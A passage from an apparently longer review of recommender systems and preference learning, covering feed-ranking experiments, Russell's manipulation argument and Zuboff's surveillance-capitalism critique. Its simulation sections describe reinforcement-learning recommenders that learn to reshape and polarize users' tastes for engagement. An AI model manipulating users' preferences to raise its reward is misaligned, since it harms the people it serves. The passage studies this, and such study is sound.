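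For tweets in general, users did prefer the algorithm's choices, so engagement is some evidence of what people want. But the difference was tiny, even though the algorithm had a record of what each person had responded to and the chronological feed made no attempt to guess which tweets anyone would like.

A few features of the audit may have affected the results. Rating about 20 tweets in a row is not much like scrolling, and some participants may have got tired. Users judged for themselves how angry a tweet was, although GPT-4, a language model, gave broadly similar ratings. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm had probably influenced whom they followed, which would make the chronological feed more like the algorithmic one and hide some of the difference between them. The audit covers a single moment, so it can't show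 whether the effect on people's opinion of their opponents lasts.

### Ranking by what people say they want

If ranking by engagement selects the wrong political tweets, one remedy is to rank by stated preference. Milli and colleagues tried this with the tweets they had already collected. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The tweets in the new feed were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those Twitter had selected.

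But almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing people fewer tweets from the other political side and less abuse of their own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same. Participants' opinions of the two sides were also no better than with Twitter's selection. People who say they want less hostility may mostly want less of it directed at their own side.

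This result may partly reflect a lack of choice. Each person's pool held only about 20 tweets, half of them selected based on engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Tweets could also receive only three possible scores, so many were tied, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward an out-group, hostile content fell sharply and people did not see more from their own side. But the researchers chose that rule, not the users, so the improved feed was no longer based on stated preferences alone.

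The effect may also depend on the kind of group. Milli and colleagues describe earlier research on Facebook in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from others of their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced this. They suggest that people may favor their own race or religion mostly by reflex but favor their own political side more deliberately. If so, asking people to reflect will reduce some biases but not others.

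A newer study suggests that people who choose deliberately may still keep a mix of political views in their feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), young American adults had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from reliable sources but had not engaged more with such posts in the mock feed. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting many more like it.

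In interviews, 20 of these people arranged a feed for an invented user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds put trustworthy sources near the top and resembled a feed ranked by engagement less than a random selection would have. The feeds leaned left, as the participants tended to, but their political views were about as mixed as those in the engagement feed.

The mix of views is encouraging, but it is weak evidence against the Twitter result. Participants were designing a feed for someone else while a researcher listened, and many of them were probably thinking about what a person ought to read. Kim and colleagues had also chosen the 15 available posts to cover both sides. They left out the four people whose behavior matched their stated preferences because they wanted to learn how people explain the mismatch, so the study can't show how common the mismatch is.

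Ranking by stated preference also requires people to state their preferences, which they rarely do. One way around this is to ask about general values instead of individual posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranks tweets from a user's own feed according to a chosen value. Choosing a value takes much less effort than rating tweets one by one, but the tweets come from the feed that Twitter ranks by engagement, so re-ranking can't restore anything the algorithm has already left out.

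### Should the reflective self decide?

All of this research, apart from the work on product traps, gives special weight to what people want when they stop and think. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. That choice greatly affects the utility calculation. In the 14-item example, utility is only 1 because the last 4 items are assigned no value. If the impulsive self enjoyed each of them as much as the user would have enjoyed doing something else, and that enjoyment counted, utility would still be 5.

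The best reason to favor the reflective self is that people act on its preferences when they have the chance. Participants in the time-limit experiment paid to restrict themselves, and most kept their limits for weeks, after the novelty had worn off. Allcott and colleagues also found that both the payments and the limits did more good for people who had said beforehand that they wanted to cut down, so those people had meant what they said.

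But a person who plans their evening in the morning doesn't yet know how tired they will be. They may say in a survey that they want documentaries and then watch comedy after a hard day at work, and that choice isn't necessarily a mistake. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements because what people say often fails to predict what they do, and because people may give the answer they think the researcher wants. The preferences people state on reflection aren't always more generous or open-minded either, as the Twitter audit showed.

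Russell's definition of preferences, from the first section, does not fully support either side. He defines a person's preferences by which of two whole lives they would choose after watching both in full. That choice is closer to reflection than to impulse, but people who set a time limit or fill in a survey have far less information. Under this definition, clicks and survey answers are both evidence of the same preferences, but they have different errors.

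Allcott and colleagues propose a more practical test, which is whether people would choose a feature in advance. Some features are so entertaining that people would plan to spend more time on them. Others keep people scrolling even though they would have turned the feature off beforehand. Both kinds raise engagement, but only the second is addictive in the economists' sense. Researchers still know little about which features are of which kind.

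Some designs also avoid the choice between the two selves. In the time-limit experiment, some participants who reached a limit could extend it only after waiting 2, 5 or 20 minutes. Someone who really needs Instagram can wait two minutes, and a passing urge may well fade in that time. The person still decides using what they know that evening, but with less temptation.

A delay would not help the students who wanted TikTok turned off for everyone. Their preference is about what other people do, and it doesn't appear in how long they watch, the limits they set for themselves or their ratings of individual videos. The researchers found it only by asking about an option that no app offers.

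## Whether recommenders change the preferences they learn from

What people watch can change what they like. If a recommender shows someone football clips for a month and their clicks then suggest that they like football, they may have liked it already, or the recommender may have created the taste. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, call this an observer effect, because the system that measures the preferences also affects them.

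### Russell's argument about clicks

In *Human Compatible*, Russell makes the stronger claim that a system built to maximize clicks does best by changing its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. He argues that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the system would tend to make people more extreme. The system only has to repeat whatever pattern of recommendations earned more clicks, so this can happen without anyone intending it and without the system understanding politics. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this claim bold and surprising and asks what evidence supports it.

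The argument holds only if exposure can shift what people like and some preferences produce more clicks than others, either because they make people more predictable or because more content satisfies them. Since a change in taste takes time to produce more clicks, the system must also plan ahead, or the company must select systems for their long-run results.

Suppose a platform makes five recommendations to a user, each from one of two kinds of content, A or B. The user clicks on A with probability 0.6 every time. The user clicks on B with probability 0.5 the first time and 0.9 afterwards, because seeing B builds a taste for it. A system that looks only one step ahead shows A all five times, because 0.6 is higher than 0.5, and gets 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 expected clicks. A system that plans all five steps shows B every time and gets 0.5 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.1, whether B is jazz or conspiracy theories.

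Planning over two steps is enough to favor B, since over n steps A earns 0.6n clicks and B earns 0.9n − 0.4. A one-step system can also change the user's taste, even though its objective doesn't reward doing so. Recommenders sometimes try unfamiliar items to learn how people respond, and after one trial of B, the one-step system would compare 0.6 with 0.9 and show B from then on.

A company can also end up with a feed that changes users' preferences through selection, without using an algorithm that plans to change them. It might test one version that mostly shows A and another that mostly shows B, then keep whichever earns more clicks. But companies usually run such tests for only a week or two, so a version would rarely win because of a change in taste that takes months.

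YouTube's 2016 system ranked videos by how long the user would watch each one, which was close to the one-step case. Platforms have since become more interested in reinforcement learning, which can train a recommender to maximize engagement over many steps.

### A simulation of induced preference shifts

An induced preference shift is a change in users' preferences that a particular recommender causes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studied such shifts with simulated users.

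In the simulation, each user's taste and each item are directions on a circle. The closer the two directions, the more the user values the item. Users choose by the noisy-choice formula from the first section, except that β, which sets how closely choices follow utility, depends on the user's taste. It reaches 4 for tastes around 270 degrees but only 1 for tastes around 80 degrees, so users near 270 degrees are more predictable and more profitable. All users start near 130 degrees, and their tastes then drift toward whatever they expect the feed to serve well.

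The researchers trained one recommender to maximize engagement at the next step and used reinforcement learning to train another to maximize it over the long run. The long-run recommender moved users' tastes far from where they began and made them more alike. The next-step recommender did the same to a lesser degree.

To measure this without deciding which tastes are good, Carroll and colleagues compared the shifts with "safe shifts" that they were willing to trust. The two candidates were no change from the user's initial taste and the change that would occur with a random feed, which they call the natural preference shift. They rescored the items each recommender showed by how much the user would have valued them with the tastes resulting from these safe shifts. They also trained penalized recommenders to do well on both these scores and engagement.

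| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender earned the most engagement with items that the same users would not have valued at all at the start. The penalty fixed most of this. It also reduced engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalized long-run system and by about 8% compared with the one-step system, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

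A real platform can't look up its users' tastes as one can in a simulation, so the researchers trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose, and used it to predict how tastes would change under other recommenders. The model overestimated the unpenalized long-run system's total across the three scores, predicting 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33, but it still correctly ranked the penalized system higher. But the method also depends on a user model, an assumption about how choices follow from tastes, which a platform could easily get wrong.

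### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) formally defines the behavior that worries Russell. It compares a recommender with one trained the same way in an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect people's preferences. If the two would ever make different recommendations, the real one exploits user tampering. The five-step planner meets this definition because it would show A if showing B didn't build a taste for B. A music service that starts a beginner on easy jazz and works up to harder pieces would also meet it, so the definition identifies influence whether or not it is harmful.

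Their simulated recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Every article from the opposing side raises a partisan user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75%. The researchers used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the total future reward from each possible action.

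With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles to the users, who were now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it left centrists alone because nothing it did would polarize them. The strategy also worked on types of user absent from the training data.

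But tampering earned the system few extra clicks. A simple rule that recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as many. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a platform could rule out tampering without losing many clicks, at least if real users resembled these.

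Simulations like these can show that ordinary training methods will find and exploit any way to influence people's tastes, and they let researchers test remedies safely. They can't show how strong the influence is in real people, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would behave. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which a system optimizing for long-run results would act on its incentive to manipulate. Kasirzadeh and Evans had some evidence for their rule that opposing articles polarize people. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a 2023 review, describes a Twitter experiment in which posts from the other party's opinion leaders increased polarization. But the evidence is mixed, and their simulated recommender's whole strategy depends on this rule.

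### YouTube rabbit holes

The popular version of Russell's worry is the YouTube "rabbit hole", in which recommendations lead a viewer from ordinary videos to increasingly extreme ones. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues looked for this in 2020 by recording what 1,181 Americans watched. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), they found that most viewing of such channels came from a small group of people who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw or followed recommendations for extremist videos.

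This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube was turning large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists in 2020. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, because YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce the spread of such videos. The subscriptions are also hard to interpret, because someone who subscribed to an extremist channel in 2017 may have first found it through a recommendation.

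### Turning off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

Experiments can separate the effect of a feed from the views people already had. The largest took place around the 2020 US election, when academics and Meta researchers changed the feeds of consenting users. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the three-month trial of chronological feeds discussed earlier. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), the trial covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

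The posts people saw changed a good deal, but Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, polarization on issues, or hostility toward the other party (affective polarization). A companion study, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

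Meta's involvement is a reason for some caution. The academics had the final say over what they published. But Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited their independence. He also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, as Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

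In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, calculates that these experiments rule out effects on affective polarization above about 0.03 SD. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by 1.1 SD over the past 40 years. But the experiments briefly changed individual users' feeds but not their friends' feeds, and they took place after Facebook had already cut back on partisan content. Cunningham roughly guesses that the total effect of social media would be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. An effect just under 0.03 SD would then become 0.3 to 0.6 SD, so the results leave open the possibility that social media caused a large part of the rise.

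Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarization. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries have not seen a similar rise.

### Two experiments on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did find an effect on affective polarization when they re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign, without needing X's cooperation. *Science* published their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

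A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model checked the political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four of them made up about a tenth of the average feed. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group, which cut the group's exposure by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added such posts to some people's feeds, which raised their exposure by 23%.

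After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people with unchanged feeds, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that nearly reach zero. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so the study didn't measure how long the effects lasted.

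The experiment supports one part of Russell's argument, that exposure can change people's attitudes, but gives no sign that the change increases engagement. Neither version of the feed had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent, and the polarizing posts drew no more engagement than other political posts. Political posts drew more engagement than nonpolitical ones, so a feed ranked by engagement may still show people more hostility as a side effect. A week is also too short to rule out an increase in engagement that takes months to appear.

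*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's actual algorithm. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. About a quarter already used the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

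Turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, users who had it turned on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political views. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

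The algorithm showed people more posts from conservatives and political activists, and far fewer from news outlets. People who switched to it started following more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues then looked at what these people would see on a chronological feed, which contains only posts from followed accounts. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout.

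In Gauthier and colleagues' study of X, people followed some accounts because of what the algorithm had shown them. This is a problem for any system that learns from behavior, because following an account is a deliberate choice and looks like much better evidence of what someone wants than a click. The study doesn't show that X gained anything from moving people's politics, or that the algorithm promoted conservative posts because they were engaging. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

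### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | People | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | Algorithm off | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 on X | Fewer polarizing posts | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 on X | More polarizing posts | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder |
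| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 on X | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 on X | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | None detected |

Much of the disagreement disappears if algorithms have lasting effects. Most people in the Meta study had used an algorithmic feed for years. When the researchers turned it off, these people kept the accounts and groups they had come to follow, along with any opinions they had formed. The same happened on X when people left the algorithmic feed. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other traits, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

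The experiments also changed feeds in different ways. Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil posts by almost half but showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. It also reduced posts from both like-minded and opposing sources. Some of these effects may have canceled out. Piccardi and colleagues made a large change to one kind of post, which may be why their experiment changed affective polarization in a week when switching on X's whole algorithm for seven weeks didn't. X is also unusually political. About half of the posts in the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, whereas political content is a small part of what people see on Facebook.

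None of these studies would detect changes in what people choose to post, a limit that Milli and colleagues also point out in their Twitter audit. If politicians learn that insults spread and post more of them, even people on a chronological feed will see more insults.

None of the experiments compared a recommender that plans ahead with one that doesn't, so none directly tests Russell's claim. Some found that feeds modestly influenced political attitudes, while others detected no effect. Platforms' systems may have learned to influence attitudes in order to earn more clicks. This hypothesis is plausible, but its support comes mainly from simulations.

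### Which preferences count?

A learner can create a problem for preference learning without manipulating anyone on purpose. Suppose the user in the earlier example has seen B five times and now loves it. To assess whether B was the right thing to show, the table scores both choices in expected clicks under three versions of the user's preferences. The last row assumes a random feed that would have shown A or B with equal probability at each step.

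| Preferences used to judge the five items | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at each step | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Those the user had at the start | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Those the user would have had with a random feed | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The user's behavior doesn't settle which row is correct. The first row rewards the recommender for changing the user. The second protects the user from manipulation, but it would also penalize introducing anyone to jazz. Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly object that if someone becomes interested in politics on their own, a system tied to their old preferences will keep treating them as uninterested. The third row allows for ordinary change, but B wins there only because even a random feed would probably have shown it early on. Calling the result of a random feed natural is also odd, since nobody's tastes develop that way.

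Russell's definition of preferences doesn't settle the question either. The person who watches the two films of possible lives already has tastes, and someone who has spent a year with B may choose differently than they would have a year earlier. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* raises a similar objection, that what people want changes from one minute to the next. The assistance game avoids the issue by assuming that the reward function stays the same whatever the machine does. The same difficulty would arise for an assistant that talks to someone every day, especially a language model trained to please its users.

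Many people choose to acquire a taste, as when they take up running or learn to cook, so one could ask people in advance whether they want to acquire a particular one. This would rule out changes that they wouldn't agree to beforehand, but people can't always judge a taste they have never had. Asking afterwards wouldn't reliably separate good changes from bad ones, because someone who has come to love something will probably be glad of the change, whether it is jazz or a conspiracy theory.

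## Surveillance capitalism: the critique and its critics

Russell worries that a recommender built to maximize clicks might change people's tastes without anyone intending it. Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, argues that companies that track people's behavior are bound to try to change it eventually. Her 2019 book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, gave opponents of tracking much of their vocabulary. Some of the book's sharpest critics dislike tracking as much as she does.

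### From experience to steering

Naughton (2019), in *'The goal is to automate us'*, interviewed Zuboff for the Observer, a British newspaper. Her argument there has five steps:

1. Companies treat human experience as free raw material. They record what people search for, where they go and whom they talk to, and claim the records as their own property.
2. Some of this data improves the service. The rest is behavioral surplus, meaning behavioral data beyond what the company needs to provide or improve the service.
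3. Software turns the surplus into predictions of what people will do, and companies sell the predictions to other businesses.
4. Better predictions sell for more, so companies compete to collect more data and more kinds of data. This takes them beyond the computer screen to people's phones, homes and faces.
5. The best way to predict behavior is to influence it, so companies end up steering people toward what the buyers want.

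A hypothetical navigation app needs a driver's location to give her directions. If the company also keeps a year of her journeys to work out when she tends to stop for fast food, those records are surplus. The company can sell a burger chain the chance to reach her at those times, and eventually it can send her home by a route that passes the restaurant. The Intercept (2019) reports that Zuboff finds the old saying about free services, that you are the product, too weak. In this example, the product is the company's prediction of what the driver will do, and she is only an input to it.

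Zuboff calls the ability to shape behavior in this way "instrumentarian power". It works through connected devices and serves somebody else's purposes. Totalitarian governments used terror and wanted people to believe in them, but a company that profits from the detour doesn't care what the driver believes. The driver loses what Zuboff calls the "right to the future tense", the right to decide for herself what she will do.

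### Google around 2001

In Zuboff's account, surveillance capitalism began at Google in about 2001. The dot-com crash had made investors impatient, and Google's leaders gave up their stated dislike of advertising. The company already logged users' searches and clicks, which people in the industry called "data exhaust", and it began using these logs to predict which ads people would click. Between 2001 and 2004, when Google first sold shares to the public, its revenue rose by 3,590%. Sheryl Sandberg, a Google executive, moved to Facebook in 2008 and, Zuboff says, took the model with her.

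The historian Kenneth Lipartito (2021), in *Surveillance Capitalism*, notes that Zuboff also gives weight to the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which the US government had little wish to restrain companies that were good at tracking people. At about that time, Lipartito met Michael Hayden, then director of the National Security Agency, who was clear that the agency had to learn from private companies.

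The growth in revenue shows that Google's ads succeeded commercially, but not how much of the growth came from behavioral surplus. Google was also gaining users, and a search ad can rely mainly on the words someone has just typed, such as "hiking boots". To predict which boot ad people will click, Google needs records of many users' clicks, but not a profile of each user.

### Which steps hold up

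Plenty of evidence supports the first step. Naughton recalls Facebook's Beacon, which reported users' online activity to their friends without the users' knowledge. Some third-party trackers also set cookies after a visitor has refused them.

The second step depends on separating data that improves the service from surplus data, which is hard to do. YouTube's record of what someone has watched improves their recommendations, and it also keeps them watching ads. The distinction works even worse for an assistant, because if the service consists of knowing the user, almost any fact about them might improve it and almost nothing would count as surplus. It seems more useful to ask who uses the data and for whose benefit.

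Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights activist, is the main source of doubts about the third step. In *How to destroy surveillance capitalism*, he accuses Zuboff of believing tech companies' sales pitches to advertisers but nothing else they say. Advertisers buy a lot of targeting, but they may be mistaken about how well it works, or have no alternative. The brokers' labels sold even though they did no better than chance, which supports Doctorow's argument.

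Doctorow has another explanation for the fourth step, the appetite for ever more data. People get used to each new trick, so companies need fresh data just to stay as effective as before. Storage is cheap, managers believe that enough data will let them control customers, and the penalties for losing data are tiny. This account predicts the same collection as Zuboff's without assuming that the data gives companies that control.

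The fifth step has the weakest evidence. Zuboff quotes an unnamed data scientist who said that companies can "engineer the context around a particular behaviour and force change that way", which is the kind of boast Doctorow distrusts. Her other examples include Facebook's experiments on emotional contagion and the phone game Pokémon Go. In the best-known Facebook experiment, the company hid some cheerful or gloomy posts from about 689,000 users, and the emotional words in those users' own posts changed by roughly one word in a thousand. Businesses paid Pokémon Go to bring players to them, and it did, but a game can do this by putting a prize in a restaurant, without predicting anything about the individual player.

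Doctorow argues that most of what people call manipulation is ordinary targeting or lying. Companies find people who are already receptive, as when a diaper seller advertises near a maternity ward, or they deceive people who don't know better. Tricks that do bypass judgment, such as countdown timers on a checkout page, tend to wear off. For example, Zynga, the maker of FarmVille, had lost half its users by 2013, two years after its peak. Even tripling a purchase rate can leave it below 1% if it starts far below that.

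Doctorow's arithmetic counts against the idea that ads control minds, but small effects can still earn a lot of money when a company shows billions of ads. The claim that tricks wear off also looks too general. In the 2020 experiment with time limits, people still struggled to control their use of apps that had been around for years.

### Would breaking up the companies help?

Doctorow states the disagreement in his 2020 summary of the book for Boing Boing: "Big Tech is a monopoly problem." Google handles more than 86% of web searches, and most people never look past the first page of results. If that page gives the wrong length for the Brooklyn Bridge, millions of people will believe it without anyone having to persuade them.

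Doctorow thinks monopoly also does more damage to the right to the future tense than advertising does. An ad might nudge someone toward a certain phone, but a 1998 US law against tampering with digital locks lets the phone's maker decide which apps run on it and who may repair it. Zuboff praises Apple for charging customers instead of spying on them, and Doctorow replies that they still can't shop anywhere else.

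Zuboff replies that there may be good reasons to break up the largest companies, but that doing so would produce more and smaller surveillance capitalists. The record of the data brokers supports her. That market has many competitors but has produced neither privacy nor accuracy, probably because the people in the profiles aren't the brokers' customers and can't take their business elsewhere. Competition can protect people from a search engine or assistant they choose, but it protects them much less from companies they have never heard of.

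### Old capitalism and older surveillance

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, attacked the book from the left in a 12,000-word review for The Baffler. As Lipartito summarizes it, Morozov argues that ordinary capitalism explains most of what Zuboff describes, since companies have always expanded into new parts of life and disregarded laws that got in their way. Morozov also thinks she dwells on the concerns of the middle class in rich countries and neglects the poorly paid workers who assemble the phones and the children who mine the cobalt.

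Zuboff believes that capitalism is mostly beneficial when governments restrain it, and that surveillance capitalism is a perversion of it. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, Zuboff (2022) calls surveillance capitalism "what happened when US democracy stood down". Morozov's explanation, the profit motive, is perhaps too broad, because it alone doesn't explain why some companies track people much more than others. But it is a useful warning that a company funded by subscriptions also wants to grow, and may find reasons to collect data that have nothing to do with ads.

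Historians dispute that any of this was unprecedented. Lipartito notes that Americans condemned credit reporting as spying in the mid-nineteenth century, and that marketing departments have studied the buying public for over a century. Employers and slaveholders watched workers long before that. Even the term "surveillance capitalism" appeared in print in 2014, in an article by John Bellamy Foster and Robert McChesney. Zuboff can fairly answer that no Victorian credit agency could follow a person from page to page all day. The history still matters for remedies, because lenders, insurers and employers would have their own reasons to watch people even if targeted ads were banned.

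Lipartito doesn't conclude that all surveillance is bad. Strangers in a large society need some way to decide whom to trust. People in Scandinavia have long accepted a good deal of official record-keeping, perhaps because their laws let them see what the authorities do, or because they already trusted one another.

### What free services are worth

Economists tend to start from what people would lose without the services, which is a great deal by the earlier estimates. Because the services are free, people who couldn't afford a subscription get them too. If users care little about the data they trade for search, maps and video, this looks like a good bargain.

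Zuboff denies that the arrangement is a bargain. She argues that people depend on these services for work, school and health care, and that the companies hide the tracking, so using a service doesn't mean agreeing to be tracked. The ICO's survey gives her some support, since far fewer people approved of ad-funded sites once they knew how the ad auctions work.

Both sides can be right, because a service can be very valuable without needing all the tracking that comes with it. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare the same service with more and less tracking. Estimates of what people would lose if the whole platform disappeared don't isolate the value of the tracking.

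### Harms that don't need accurate predictions

Zuboff's most dramatic claims depend on accurate predictions. A lender can't single out desperate people, for example, if it can't tell who they are. But many of the harms she and Doctorow describe would be just as bad if every inference were wrong.

Stored records can leak, and thieves can use them without profiling anyone's personality. Doctorow cites Home Depot, which disclosed in 2014 that it had lost the card details of 53 million customers. The company settled for about 34 cents per customer, a third of it as credit toward a monitoring service.

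Governments can also demand or buy what companies have collected. In *Notes from the New Frontier of Power* (early 2025), Zuboff warned of a "fusion scenario" in which companies let the state use their data and the state protects them from regulation. Doctorow says Zuboff's theory treats state surveillance as a relic, but the two now largely agree on this point.

Unequal knowledge is itself a harm. Zuboff asks who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides. For years, Facebook's users could not learn that an angry reaction counted as much as five likes, which gave the company power over them whether or not it understood their anger.

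People also behave differently when they believe someone might be watching, even if no one is. They may avoid looking up an illness or an unpopular idea.

Inaccurate predictions can cause a separate harm when someone, such as an insurer, acts on a wrong label. More accurate predictions would fix that problem but make the lender's targeting more harmful.

### A watcher that sells nothing

Zuboff once proposed something close to a personal assistant. In *The Support Economy* (2002), written with James Maxmin, a fictional couple, Lillian and Carlos Acero, rely on an "Advocate" named David. As Lipartito retells it, David pays their bills, tracks their appointments and helps them choose a computer for their daughter. When an airline cancels Lillian's flight, he rebooks it, changes the hotel and tells the family. David is human, but he depends on a digital platform that captures "all relevant transactions"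 for each individual.

Lipartito points out that this is much the same technology that Zuboff later condemned. Competing networks of firms would all have been able to draw on the data, which Zuboff would surely have attacked in 2019. The networks would also have judged advocates by performance metrics, which can be as poor a proxy for a client's interests as watch time is for a viewer's.

The later book opens with a happier example, the Aware Home, which engineers at Georgia Tech designed in 2000. Sensors in the house and on the occupants' bodies would record much of their lives, but the data would belong to the occupants alone. Elsewhere Zuboff scorns data ownership as a remedy, comparing it to haggling over how many hours a seven-year-old may work. A company can give users ownership of their posts and still keep what it has inferred from details such as their exclamation points. The two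 positions are consistent if she objects to collecting data for other people's markets rather than to collecting it at all.

So what would remain of her critique if a watcher sold nothing and served only the person it watched?

| Harm | Needs accurate predictions? | Remains with such a watcher? |
|---|---|---|
| A seller exploits someone's weak moment | Yes | No |
| An insurer acts on a wrong label | No, it needs an error | Only if the profile gets out |
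| Thieves or officials obtain the records | No | Yes |
| The user holds back because of being watched | No | Partly, depending on trust |
| Visitors and correspondents end up in the records | No | Yes |
| The user can't tell what the system has inferred | No | Yes, unless it shows them |

Storing less, or keeping the records on the user's own device, would reduce some of these risks, but the assistant's loyalty to its user would not reduce them by itself. People who didn't hire the assistant are a particular difficulty, because an assistant that reads Lillian's email also reads what her sister wrote to her.

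The right to the future tense is harder to apply to such an assistant. Zuboff objects to steering people for somebody else's profit, which the assistant wouldn't do. But suppose it correctly predicts that Lillian will want to see her mother on Sunday, and books the train before she has thought about it. She gets the trip she would have chosen, but the assistant has made the decision for her. Russell's hotel-booking robot would ask first, but only while it is uncertain about what she wants, so it would have reason to ask less often as it learned more about her. Someone who values making the decision for its own sake would want it to ask even when it is certain.

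### Zuboff and Doctorow on AI

In 2019 Zuboff told Naughton that nearly every "digital assistant" was just another way to supply behavioral data. In a commentary for the Harvard Kennedy School, written shortly before OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, she treats ads in chatbots as the next stage of the same business. She also objects to Google's use of personal data from Gmail and its other services. Google says people can opt in, but Zuboff fears that anyone who isn't vigilant will expose very personal material.

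She notes that OpenAI needs new revenue to cover its enormous costs. This resembles her account of Google, which had a popular service, impatient investors and a store of user data when it turned to ads in 2001.

Zuboff's remedies have become more drastic. In 2019 she called the European Union's data protection law a good start. Zuboff (2026), in *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, calls for abolishing surveillance capitalism, as with child labor and slavery, and blames a group of corporate leaders for the collapse of democracy around the world. Blue Labyrinths' *Zuboff's dystopia* (2026) explains the reasoning that misinformation attracts unusually high engagement, so companies that don't care what they spread make money from it. Facebook's own findings about reshares and angry reactions support that reasoning, but they don't show that feeds are the main cause of democratic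 decline.

Doctorow is more worried about who controls AI than about its power to persuade. He calls a person whom technology makes more capable a "centaur", and a person whom technology directs a "reverse centaur". Salon (2026) gives Uber and Amazon as examples of the second, because their algorithms combine surveillance with very low wages. By these definitions, the same screen-reading assistant could make an employee either one, depending on whether the employee or the boss controls it.

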